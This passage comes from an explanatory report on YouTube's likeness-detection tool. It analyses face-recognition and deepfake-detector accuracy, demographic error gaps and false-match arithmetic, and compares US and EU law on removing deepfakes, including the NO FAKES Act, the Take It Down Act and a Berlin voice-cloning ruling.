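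### Recognising one face among millions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face matching, the tool's first task. In its one-to-many test, companies submit software that searches for a face in a gallery of up to 12 million people. The French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of the latest scenarios and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, but it didn't give the error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, with a threshold that gave a false match in one of every thousand searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

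These results are for still photographs, mostly taken by officials. In a talk in June, NIST's Patrick Grother listed the conditions for near-perfect results. According to his *Face Recognition* (2026), a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database if the reference picture isn't too old and the new picture is reasonably good and hasn't been manipulated. Likeness detection has to work on video that has been manipulated.

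NIST's video test is closer to what YouTube does. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) covers 31 algorithms from 11 developers. In the hardest part, the algorithms had to recognise celebrities in almost 700 minutes of news video, using a gallery of 935 people. The best algorithm missed 20 percent of them, compared with 62 percent in 2015. Celebrities in news footage often face away from the camera, and the reference pictures were not taken under controlled conditions either. On the other sets in the comparison, such as passengers at a boarding gate or people in a sports arena, the best algorithms missed 5 percent or fewer.

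YouTube should be able to do better than 20 percent on a typical scam, because someone who fakes Ana to sell diet pills will want her face large and turned towards the viewer. YouTube also has a selfie video and her uploads to work from. NIST barred the software it tested from using graphics processors and limited its time per frame. But a fake that shows her briefly or from the side could be as hard to match as the news footage. NIST also used only genuine footage in its test.

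### False matches are more common for some groups

NIST also measures whether software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test with a gallery of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and by four regions of birth. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for East European women who weren't in the gallery gave a false match. One algorithm then gave false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, while another's rate for any group was no more than three times its rate for East European women.

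Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, giving the software more chances to make a mistake. NIST therefore also estimates how often an algorithm confuses any two people from the same group. By this measure, one algorithm confused West African women with each other about 60 times as often as it did East European women, and another did so about four times as often.

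NIST finds more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, old people and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions. These errors happen even with good photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says one possible cause is that developers trained the software on too few pictures of those groups. Missed matches differ much less between groups and depend more on picture quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin.

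If YouTube's software follows the general pattern, a Nigerian woman who enrols will have to look through more videos of strangers than a Polish man will, and she will be more likely to complain by mistake about someone who resembles her. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. If YouTube used that threshold for everyone, her list would be shorter, but the tool would miss more fakes of both of them.

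### Whether a deepfake still matches the person it imitates

There is a good technical reason to expect that face recognition can usually match a face swap of Ana to her, even though it is not a picture of her. According to *NullSwap* (2025), the common face-swap programs run a picture of the person to be imitated through a face-recognition network and feed the resulting vector into the network that draws the new face. The programs are therefore designed to produce a face with much the same vector, and YouTube's tool probably works by comparing such vectors.

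Experiments mostly support this. *DeepFakes* (2018) ran 620 face-swapped videos through two recognition systems, which usually matched them to the person imitated. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) compared each swapped face with the person imitated and the person whose face the software had replaced. In every dataset but one, the swapped face was on average closer to the person imitated. The exception contained many bad swaps that didn't look much like the intended person. Software would miss some of those, but they would also fool fewer viewers.

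Other deepfakes keep the person's own face and change only its expression, which *An Experimental Evaluation on Deepfake Detection using Deep Face Recognition* (2021) calls an expression swap. A scammer could take one of Ana's cooking videos, alter her mouth and add a cloned voice. The tool should match this video easily because the face is hers, but the video is harder to recognise as a fake because most of the picture is real.

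People can also alter their photographs before posting them, so that face-swapping software copies less of their identity. *ID-Eraser* (2026) tested one such method on video by comparing swaps made from altered and unaltered pictures. With the swapping program SimSwap, the similarity between the two sets of swaps fell to between 0.30 and 0.41, depending on the recognition network. Another program, E4S, was less affected, with scores between 0.49 and 0.57. If Ana used such a method, a fake of her might score too low for YouTube's tool to find it. The fake would probably look less like her too, but a caption with her name could still convince some viewers.

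There is less evidence about scenes generated entirely by AI, like the rooftop fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise. The studies above tested altered footage, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often face recognition identifies the real person in a fully generated video. A very famous face will probably match, but the result is harder to predict for a less famous person, since the generator has had only a photograph or two to work from.

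### Telling a deepfake from a real recording

The tool's second task is to tell whether AI made or altered the video. Detectors do this very well on older research datasets. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector called DFDT with an AUC of around 99 percent on controlled datasets. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing would get 50 percent. On WildDeepfake, a set of fakes collected from the internet, DFDT got only 80 or 81 percent.

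*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the most widely cited test of this kind, uses material that circulated in 2024, collected from social media and from users of a deepfake detection service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On this material, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector whose AUC fell by half from 96 percent would be at 48 percent, no better than random guessing.

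Commercial detectors and open-source ones given extra training on the new material did better, but none was as accurate as forensic analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy. The paper also cites a benchmark by the identity-checking company Sumsub in which lowering the picture quality, which any scammer can do, defeated most open-source detectors.

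Some of the poor results may be the testers' fault. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took a simple open-source method that had done badly on Deepfake-Eval-2024 and tuned its settings more carefully. Its accuracy rose 18 points to 81 percent, just below the leading commercial detector's 82 percent. They seem to have used still images, which are easier to handle than video. YouTube has far more video to train on, so it may do better still. But the fakes in the benchmark are two years old, and generators have improved a great deal since.

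With an accuracy of 80 percent, the tool would list mostly genuine clips. Suppose, with invented figures, that other channels post 1,000 real clips and 10 deepfakes of a newsreader every month. The tool matches her face in all of them, and its second test is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of video. She would see 8 deepfakes and 200 real clips, so only about 4 percent of her matches would be fakes.

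The enrolled person can catch both kinds of false alarm more reliably than the software can. She knows whether she ever gave the interview, and Grother notes that people may do better than software with faces they know well, though software is far better with strangers. This is a good reason for YouTube to keep the second test loose.

### How rare errors add up

Grother uses the example of a casino to show how even a very accurate system produces false matches. The casino has pictures of 500 known cheats, and its software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the software makes five million comparisons and raises about five false alarms.

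YouTube makes vastly more comparisons than a casino. Suppose that one million people have enrolled and that a day's uploads contain ten million faces. Both figures are invented, and the second is probably low, since people upload over 20 million videos a day. The tool compares every face with every template, which makes

$$10^{6}\times 10^{7}=10^{13}$$

comparisons a day. If one comparison in a billion gives a false match, there will be 10,000 false matches a day. Each enrolled person will get 0.01 a day, or 3.65 a year.

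Now suppose that somebody fakes each of these people once a year and the tool finds 90 percent of the fakes. An average person's list will then gain 0.9 deepfakes and 3.65 false matches a year. For a false match rate *r*, the share of matches that are deepfakes of the right person is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+365\times 10^{7}\times r}$$

which comes to about one in five when *r* is one in a billion. The table repeats the calculation for two higher rates. The middle one, 6.3 in 100 million, is NIST's estimate for pairs of East European women at the threshold in its demographic test.

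| False match rate | False matches a day, everyone | False matches a year, each person | Share of matches that are deepfakes of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10,000 | 3.65 | about 1 in 5 |
| 6.3 in 100 million | 630,000 | about 230 | about 1 in 260 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 3,650 | about 1 in 4,100 |

At one in a million, Ana would get ten videos of strangers every day. The people in the uploads would be affected too. Grother gives the chance that a stranger's face matches at least one of *N* people as

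$$1-(1-r)^{N}$$

With a million people enrolled, the chance that a face is falsely matched to at least one of them is 0.1 percent if the false match rate is one in a billion per comparison, but 63 percent if it is one in a million. At the higher rate, most faces on YouTube would appear on some enrolled person's list of matches.

Most videos of strangers are genuine, so if the second test is right 80 percent of the time, it would remove four in five of the false matches. It would also miss a fifth of the deepfakes. At a false match rate of one in a billion, each person would then get 0.73 false matches and 0.72 deepfakes a year, so about half of the matches would be actual deepfakes of that person. At a rate of one in a million, each person would still get two false matches a day.

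YouTube tells people that a short or empty list is normal. Such lists would be unlikely if the tool wrongly matched strangers once in a million comparisons, so YouTube probably uses a much stricter threshold. The 90 percent in the example could therefore be too high.

The calculation simplifies in several ways. It assumes that false matches fall evenly on everyone, but a stranger who looks like Ana and posts a video every day could give her 365 a year while other people get none. About 0.7 percent of people in the United States have an identical twin, and the software can barely tell such twins apart. Very small faces also cause errors. Grother shows two different people getting a high score when one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels. On the other hand, some search algorithms keep the rate of false matches roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the total might rise more slowly than in the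 example.

### What YouTube has said about removals

YouTube has disclosed only one outcome of this matching, that it leads to few removals, and has given no figure for it. In March 2026, Axios reported that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Hanif, the vice president of creator products, described most of what they found as "fairly benign or additive" to their businesses. In April, eWeek quoted YouTube as calling the number of removals "very small". Sato used the same phrase for the number of removal requests.

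A small number of removals could mean that people made few requests, perhaps because they had little to complain about, or that they made many and YouTube's reviewers refused most of them. Axios and Sato both refer to requests, so the first explanation is more likely, but YouTube doesn't seem to have given a number for either requests or removals, then or since.

YouTube also hasn't said what it is comparing the number with. A thousand requests would be very few out of ten million matches, but quite a lot out of two thousand.

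Hanif was talking about the people who used the tool before March, nearly all of them creators who earn money on YouTube. A video that copies them may bring them new viewers, which is presumably what he meant by "additive". A schoolteacher or a candidate for governor gains nothing from a deepfake, so the proportion of harmful matches could be quite different for the people who joined later.

### Why there might be so few requests

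Harmful deepfakes of enrolled people may be rare. Hanif's remark supports this for the videos that creators saw, but it doesn't cover the fakes that the tool missed, because nobody reviews those. At least some creators have plenty to review. Doctor Mike, for example, goes through dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. PPC Land also found that scam deepfakes of creators were still on YouTube in January.

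Missed fakes would also keep the number of requests down. The tool doesn't search older uploads, and at the time of Hanif's remark it matched only faces. The tests of deepfake detectors suggest that it could also miss many new face fakes. The number of requests isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from the first. Suppose that in one month there are 20 harmful fakes, the tool finds 18, and people request the removal of all 18. In another month there are 200, the tool finds 60, and people request the removal of 18. YouTube receives 18 requests each time, but in the second month nobody uses the tool to request the removal of the other 182 harmful fakes.

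Many matches may also be genuine footage, which the privacy rules don't cover. If a creator's matches are mostly short clips from her own videos, she can request few removals under those rules. She might request some through the copyright form, but YouTube may not count those as likeness removals. Clips can also advertise her channel, so they fit "benign or additive" as well as any AI video does.

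Some people will see a deepfake of themselves and decide to leave it up. A fan may have put a creator into a film scene as a joke, or the creator may have made the AI version himself. This is the most natural reading of Hanif's words. Creators who depend on attention also have more reason than most people to tolerate deepfakes of themselves.

Removals may be few because people give up, which would be the least comfortable explanation for YouTube. They may stop opening the list after too many irrelevant matches, or expect YouTube to refuse their requests. One of the creators quoted by Malwarebytes doubted that the company acts on reports. Hanif's remark doesn't rule out that people are giving up, since he didn't say how many matches they look at.

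Genuine clips and tolerated AI videos probably account for most of the unchallenged matches. YouTube acknowledges that the tool matches genuine clips, Hanif's description fits both kinds, and the detector tests make it likely that the tool lists a lot of real footage. Missed fakes could be just as important, but they would not appear in YouTube's count. eWeek fairly concluded that wider access is not yet proven protection. The small number of removals isn't evidence that the tool fails either, because even a tool that found every fake would lead to few requests if most of the fakes were harmless.

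### Figures that would separate the explanations

YouTube could test most of these explanations with data that it already has or could easily collect.

| Explanation | What YouTube could measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few harmful fakes | Harmful deepfakes in a random sample of uploads showing enrolled people, checked by hand | Almost none |
| Missed fakes | Share of planted test fakes that the tool finds | Low |
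| Genuine footage | Share of a random sample of matches that are real recordings | High |
| Tolerance | Reasons people give for archiving AI videos | Mostly that the video is harmless or useful |
| Giving up | Share of matches that people open, and share of requests that YouTube grants | Low for either |

The sample of matches would also show how many contain the wrong person. YouTube should report that figure separately for different groups, given the gaps NIST found.

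The planted fakes would matter most, because counting matches or requests can't show what the tool misses. YouTube could ask volunteers to enrol, make deepfakes of them with current generators and upload the videos from ordinary accounts. If it planted 1,000 and the tool found 900, YouTube would know the detection rate for that kind of fake to within about two percentage points.

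## Whether the platform or the law should decide over a person's likeness

When Ana asks YouTube to take down the diet-pill video, the company applies its own privacy rules. In the United States, no federal law requires it to remove a fake unless the fake is sexual. If YouTube refuses, Ana has little chance of getting a court to overrule it, and Leo has just as little if YouTube blocks his sketch about Ruth Calder. Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would give both of them legal rights and change how YouTube handles their complaints.

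### Why copyright does not cover a face

Copyright protects works that people create and record, such as songs, films and Ana's cooking videos. Her face is not a work, so she has no copyright in it. Drury argues in *YouTube’s AI ‘Likeness Detection’ Tool and the Emerging Law of Digital Identity* (University of Baltimore Law Review) that deepfakes routinely escape copyright enforcement because they often copy no protected material. If a generator draws Ana from scratch, Content ID has no original recording to match.

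The actress Cindy Lee Garcia faced this problem before AI video existed. She acted for a few seconds in what she thought was an adventure film. The film's maker dubbed over her lines so that she seemed to insult the Prophet Muhammad, and after the clip appeared on YouTube in 2012 she received death threats. Garcia tried to have it removed by claiming copyright in her performance, but in *Garcia v. Google* (2015) a federal appeals court found that she probably held no such copyright.

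Copyright law also gives YouTube a reason to remove infringing videos, because a platform that does so promptly when the owner gives notice is generally not liable for them. No federal law has an equivalent rule for a person's likeness, so YouTube can set its own conditions for removal and change them at any time. Drury writes that technology companies have taken on a "quasi-regulatory role" and suggests that tools like this one may reduce public pressure for regulation.

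The article is less reliable on what happens when YouTube makes a mistake. It warns that YouTube could lose its immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most claims over what users post, if it suppresses a video because of a false match. But it then says that Section 230 protects good-faith removals even when they suppress lawful speech. The second statement is closer to the law, which is why Leo has so little recourse.

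Congress could extend something like copyright to faces and voices, but Rothman (2025), in *Copyrighting People*, questions whether copyright is the best model for dealing with deepfakes. One difficulty is that copyright is designed for trade. A songwriter can permanently sell all control of a song, but few people would want to be able to do that with their face.

### The right in the NO FAKES Act

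Senators first introduced the NO FAKES bill in July 2024, according to *NO FAKES Act*, a timeline by the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. The current version dates from May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee amended it in June. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance.

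The bill defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person, in a performance that the person never gave or whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. A documentary maker who only brightens an interview and removes background noise should be safe under this definition, but YouTube's categories for disputing a likeness claim leave that case unclear.

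The right would not depend on fame or commercial use. It would also cover people YouTube's tool leaves out. A parent could sue on behalf of a 16-year-old, and heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death. If they kept using the person's voice or likeness in public, they could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his estate could keep the right until 2047 at the latest.

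The bill treats the right as property, but a living person could only license a replica, not sell the right itself. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and last no more than ten years. A child's licence could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that cover digital replicas would be exempt from these rules.

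### How removal would work under the bill

A platform like YouTube would be liable for a user's deepfake only after it received a notice or court order about it, or deliberately avoided receiving one. It would escape liability by removing the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". It would also have to use a digital fingerprint, which identifies a specific piece of material, to remove copies that other people uploaded later.

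This would help Ana with some of the work that YouTube now leaves to her. If someone uploaded the diet-pill video again after YouTube had processed her notice, the company would have to take down the copy without another request. She would still have to find and list every copy already online. She would also still want likeness detection to find new fakes, because different footage would not match the fingerprint and the bill does not require platforms to search for faces.

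The committee's text of the bill would not require platforms to monitor uploads, apart from removing fingerprinted copies. This contradicts EFF's warning that the bill would push platforms to look for anything that might be a digital replica. But the penalties could still make platforms remove too much.

The bill excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit. Leo's sketch about bridge repairs should qualify, but YouTube would have to make that judgment. If it left the video up and a court later decided that the sketch was not satire, YouTube would owe at least $25,000, even if it had made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules. Civil-liberties groups cite a figure of $750,000, which is the maximum statutory award against a platform that had not made that effort.

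Even the lower figure is large compared with what a sketch earns. Suppose YouTube is 90 percent sure that Leo would win. A one-in-ten chance of paying $25,000 is an expected cost of $2,500 before legal fees, while a video with a few thousand views might earn a few dollars from advertising. At 99.9 percent certainty, the expected cost would still be $25. Most complainants would never sue, so the real cost would be lower, but a company that considered only money would usually remove the video.

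The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire. Extending the reduction to satire would remove much of the incentive to block videos like Leo's, while still letting Ana act against a scam that nobody could mistake for satire.

### Leo's appeal under the bill

Earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains. The 2026 version adds a counter-notice modelled on copyright law. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the platform restores the video if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. The committee's text is weaker, because its procedure applies if the platform "opts" to restore the video, and the platform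 must first wait at least 14 days.

That wait would be too long for Leo. If Calder's campaign filed a notice on the Friday before the election and YouTube removed the video that day, Leo could perhaps send a counter-notice on Monday. The video could then return no earlier than 13 days after the vote.

Leo would also face more requirements than the campaign. Calder could sign her notice electronically, but he would have to sign by hand in front of a notary. He would have to explain under penalty of perjury why the sketch is lawful and agree that a federal court could hear a case against him. His filing would have to include his address, and Calder would receive a copy, so a satirist who works anonymously might prefer to lose the video.

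The bill gives Leo one protection that YouTube does not. Anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether the video is satire could owe at least $25,000. A penalty of that size would make the employee who reviews Calder's matches more careful, although Leo would have to go to court to collect it. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices, so it could also frighten a comedian who is in the right out of sending one.

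### YouTube's reasons for supporting it

When YouTube endorsed the 2025 version of the bill, it argued that platforms need people to tell them which fakes are unauthorised. Without such notices, it wrote, "platforms simply can’t make informed decisions". This is a fair point, since a scam and a licensed advertisement can look the same.

YouTube's statement predates the counter-notice procedure. Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms also support the 2026 bill, according to S&P Global (2026). MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) presents the industry's argument that one national rule would reduce litigation and that platforms could avoid liability by promptly removing unauthorised deepfakes.

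YouTube has several interests in the bill. Google makes the video generator Veo, and the committee's text protects makers of general-purpose generators by limiting their liability to products aimed at copying specific people without permission, such as an app advertised for making fake videos of Tom Cruise. Under the bill, using a tool to remove videos also would not by itself prove that a platform knew about a particular violation. YouTube could therefore keep running likeness detection without each removal counting as evidence against it.

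The bill might also hurt YouTube's competitors. It would require a new video site to recognise later copies of a removed deepfake, while YouTube already has Content ID. EFF has made a similar argument about copyright, predicting that laws requiring filters would assure YouTube's dominance because no competitor could afford them. The argument is weaker here, since recognising copies of one file costs far less than building Content ID, but a small site would still have to answer every notice.

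Under the NO FAKES Act, YouTube would exchange a broad but disputed immunity for a narrower one that it could keep by following the removal rules. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims under state likeness laws. The court that covers California, where YouTube has its headquarters, decided in 2007 that it does. Another allowed the Philadelphia newsreader Karen Hepp to sue Facebook in 2021 over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The NO FAKES Act would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not block claims under it.

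### Why the bill has not passed

The Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate on June 24. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at the meeting, while Alex Padilla pointed to the duties the bill places on platforms.

On September 30, Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Cruz objected, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports, and asked whether the bill might apply to the AI videos that President Trump shares or to satire from The Onion. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, replied that it had been through hearings and committee votes and was "the most baked,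 ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

The text only partly supports Cruz. The Onion could rely on the exclusion for satire, and so could the president if his videos are commentary or parody. But the exclusion helps only if a platform applies it before removing a video or restores the video soon enough to matter. To address Cruz's objection, a sponsor could shorten the 14-day wait for videos about candidates and drop the notary requirement.

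Politics has also delayed the bill. In June the White House was negotiating with Congress over a deal to pass the bill and online safety laws for children in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump over the summer that the broader package could not realistically pass the Senate. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its version of the bill by late June.

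A bill can still pass after a single objection. Cory Booker blocked Cruz's own Take It Down Act in the same way, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, but it later became law.

### What the law already requires

In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Four days before that deadline, YouTube announced that it was opening its detection tool to all adult creators, but nothing suggests that the two were connected. The law does not require platforms to search for people's faces, and it does not cover Ana's diet-pill video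 because the video contains no intimate images.

Ana could instead use her state's right of publicity law. These laws mainly cover commercial uses of a person's name or face, and some also cover the voice. California lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their likeness in advertising without permission. Rimon's *Artificial Intelligence and the Right of Publicity*, an article by a law firm, stresses that the rules vary widely between states and that people probably could not stop most media uses. Even with a fake advertisement, the easiest kind of case, Ana would have to find out who made it, and a scammer may be abroad and using a false name.

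Tennessee went further in March 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which protects voices as well as faces. Donaldson notes that this law would remain in force under the NO FAKES Act, because the federal bill preserves state claims that existed on January 2, 2025, over digital replicas. States could also keep passing laws on sexual and election-related replicas. Many state rules would therefore remain alongside the single national rule that the music industry promises.

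In the European Union, the AI Act requires whoever uses an AI system to make a deepfake to label it, and places no such duty on the person depicted or the platform that hosts it. People who use AI only for non-professional purposes are exempt, and satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirement that existing generators add machine-readable marks to their output, but left the August 2026 date for visible labels unchanged.

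| Rule | What it covers | What the platform must do | What the person depicted can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's privacy rules | Realistic fakes of an identifiable person | Whatever YouTube has promised | Removal, if YouTube agrees |
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images, real or AI-made | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Removal, and possibly a prosecution |
| State rights of publicity | Mainly commercial uses | Depends on the state and on Section 230 | Damages or a court order |
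| EU AI Act | Deepfakes in general | No duty to remove them under the labelling rule | A label for viewers |
| NO FAKES Act (not yet law) | Realistic fakes of a face or voice | Remove after notice, and block later copies | Removal, damages or a court order |

YouTube's rules have the widest practical reach in this table. They cover a non-commercial fake of a person who is not famous, and someone in a state with weak laws can use them without a lawyer. But they provide no damages, and YouTube is free to rewrite them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also lets both Ana and Leo take a dispute with YouTube to an independent body, although that body's decision would not bind the company.

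### A cloned voice in Berlin and a newsreader in Italy

European courts and regulators can also act against the person who made a fake. In August 2025 a regional court in Berlin ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for imitating the voice of Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German. The YouTuber had used an AI copy of the voice in two political videos that also promoted his online shop. The court treated the voice as part of Lehmann's right of personality, which German law gives everyone. It based the sum on the licence fee Lehmann could have charged, €2,000 a video.

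A successful privacy complaint to YouTube would have got the videos removed but won Lehmann no money. A court, unlike YouTube, could assess what the use was worth and make the uploader pay. But lawsuits are slow, and most people's voices have no market price. A court might struggle to estimate what Ana would have charged for an endorsement she would never have agreed to give.

The YouTuber argued that his videos were satire, but they used Lehmann's famous voice to make other jokes more entertaining, not to make fun of Lehmann. Leo uses Calder's face because the joke is about her voting record, and nobody else's face would make the point. YouTube could use this distinction to judge parody, which would protect most political satire without giving every comedian free use of any actor's voice.

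An Italian ruling held that deepfakes of Enrico Mentana caused harm even though they were labelled. Privacy law can therefore reach further than the AI Act's labelling rule. Under the NO FAKES Act, a defendant similarly could not escape liability by showing that the video carried an AI disclaimer.

### Whether people should earn from their matches

Unlike a copyright owner, an enrolled person cannot take the advertising income from a match. In March 2026, according to Axios, YouTube was considering a way to allow this, but it has announced no date or terms.

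The best argument for payment is that many people do not want their matches removed, as Hanif's account of creators suggests. If a fan puts a creator into a film scene and the clip gets two million views, the creator may want to keep it online and share the income. Payment could also protect lawful videos, because some people who would otherwise demand removal might accept money instead, as copyright owners usually do under Content ID.

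Most people would receive little from a share of advertising income. At a hypothetical rate of €3 per thousand views, a video would need about 670,000 views to earn the €2,000 that the Berlin court awarded for each video. A deepfake of Ana with 5,000 views would earn €15, even if she received all of it. Payment would mainly benefit celebrities, and a share of the scammer's advertising income would not help a scam victim.

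A licensing market would also create conflicts over satire. If Calder could claim the income from Leo's sketch, she would profit from a joke about her own record, and he would have less reason to make another. EFF has criticized Content ID for letting claimants collect money they could never win in court, and the same criticism applies here. A lookalike could lose income to the enrolled person she resembles.

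Payment could also affect YouTube's judgement. The company normally keeps part of the advertising income, so it would earn more from a licensed deepfake than from a removed one. It might then present payment, rather than removal, as the usual choice. YouTube could limit this risk by offering payment only after the person depicted has watched and approved a particular video, and by excluding satire from the scheme.

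A standing instruction to earn money from every match, like the policies in Content ID, would be harder to defend because it would license videos the person had never seen, including ones not yet made. The NO FAKES Act requires a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and "anything with my face in it" probably would not meet that standard. The bill's wording would suit a system where people approve each video separately.

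Some people have already signed away more rights to their likenesses than they realised. *Limits of AI-Generated Performance Licensing* (2026) considers what would happen if companies that hold broad likeness rights used them to make deepfakes or sold them to others for that purpose. Its example is American college sport, whose governing body, the NCAA, has claimed perpetual ownership of athletes' likeness rights. The ten-year limit in the NO FAKES Act would prevent new perpetual contracts, but the bill would not impose liability for uses covered by contracts signed before its enactment. If YouTube began to pay people enrolled in its tool for their likenesses, the NCAA might claim the money due to a former player.
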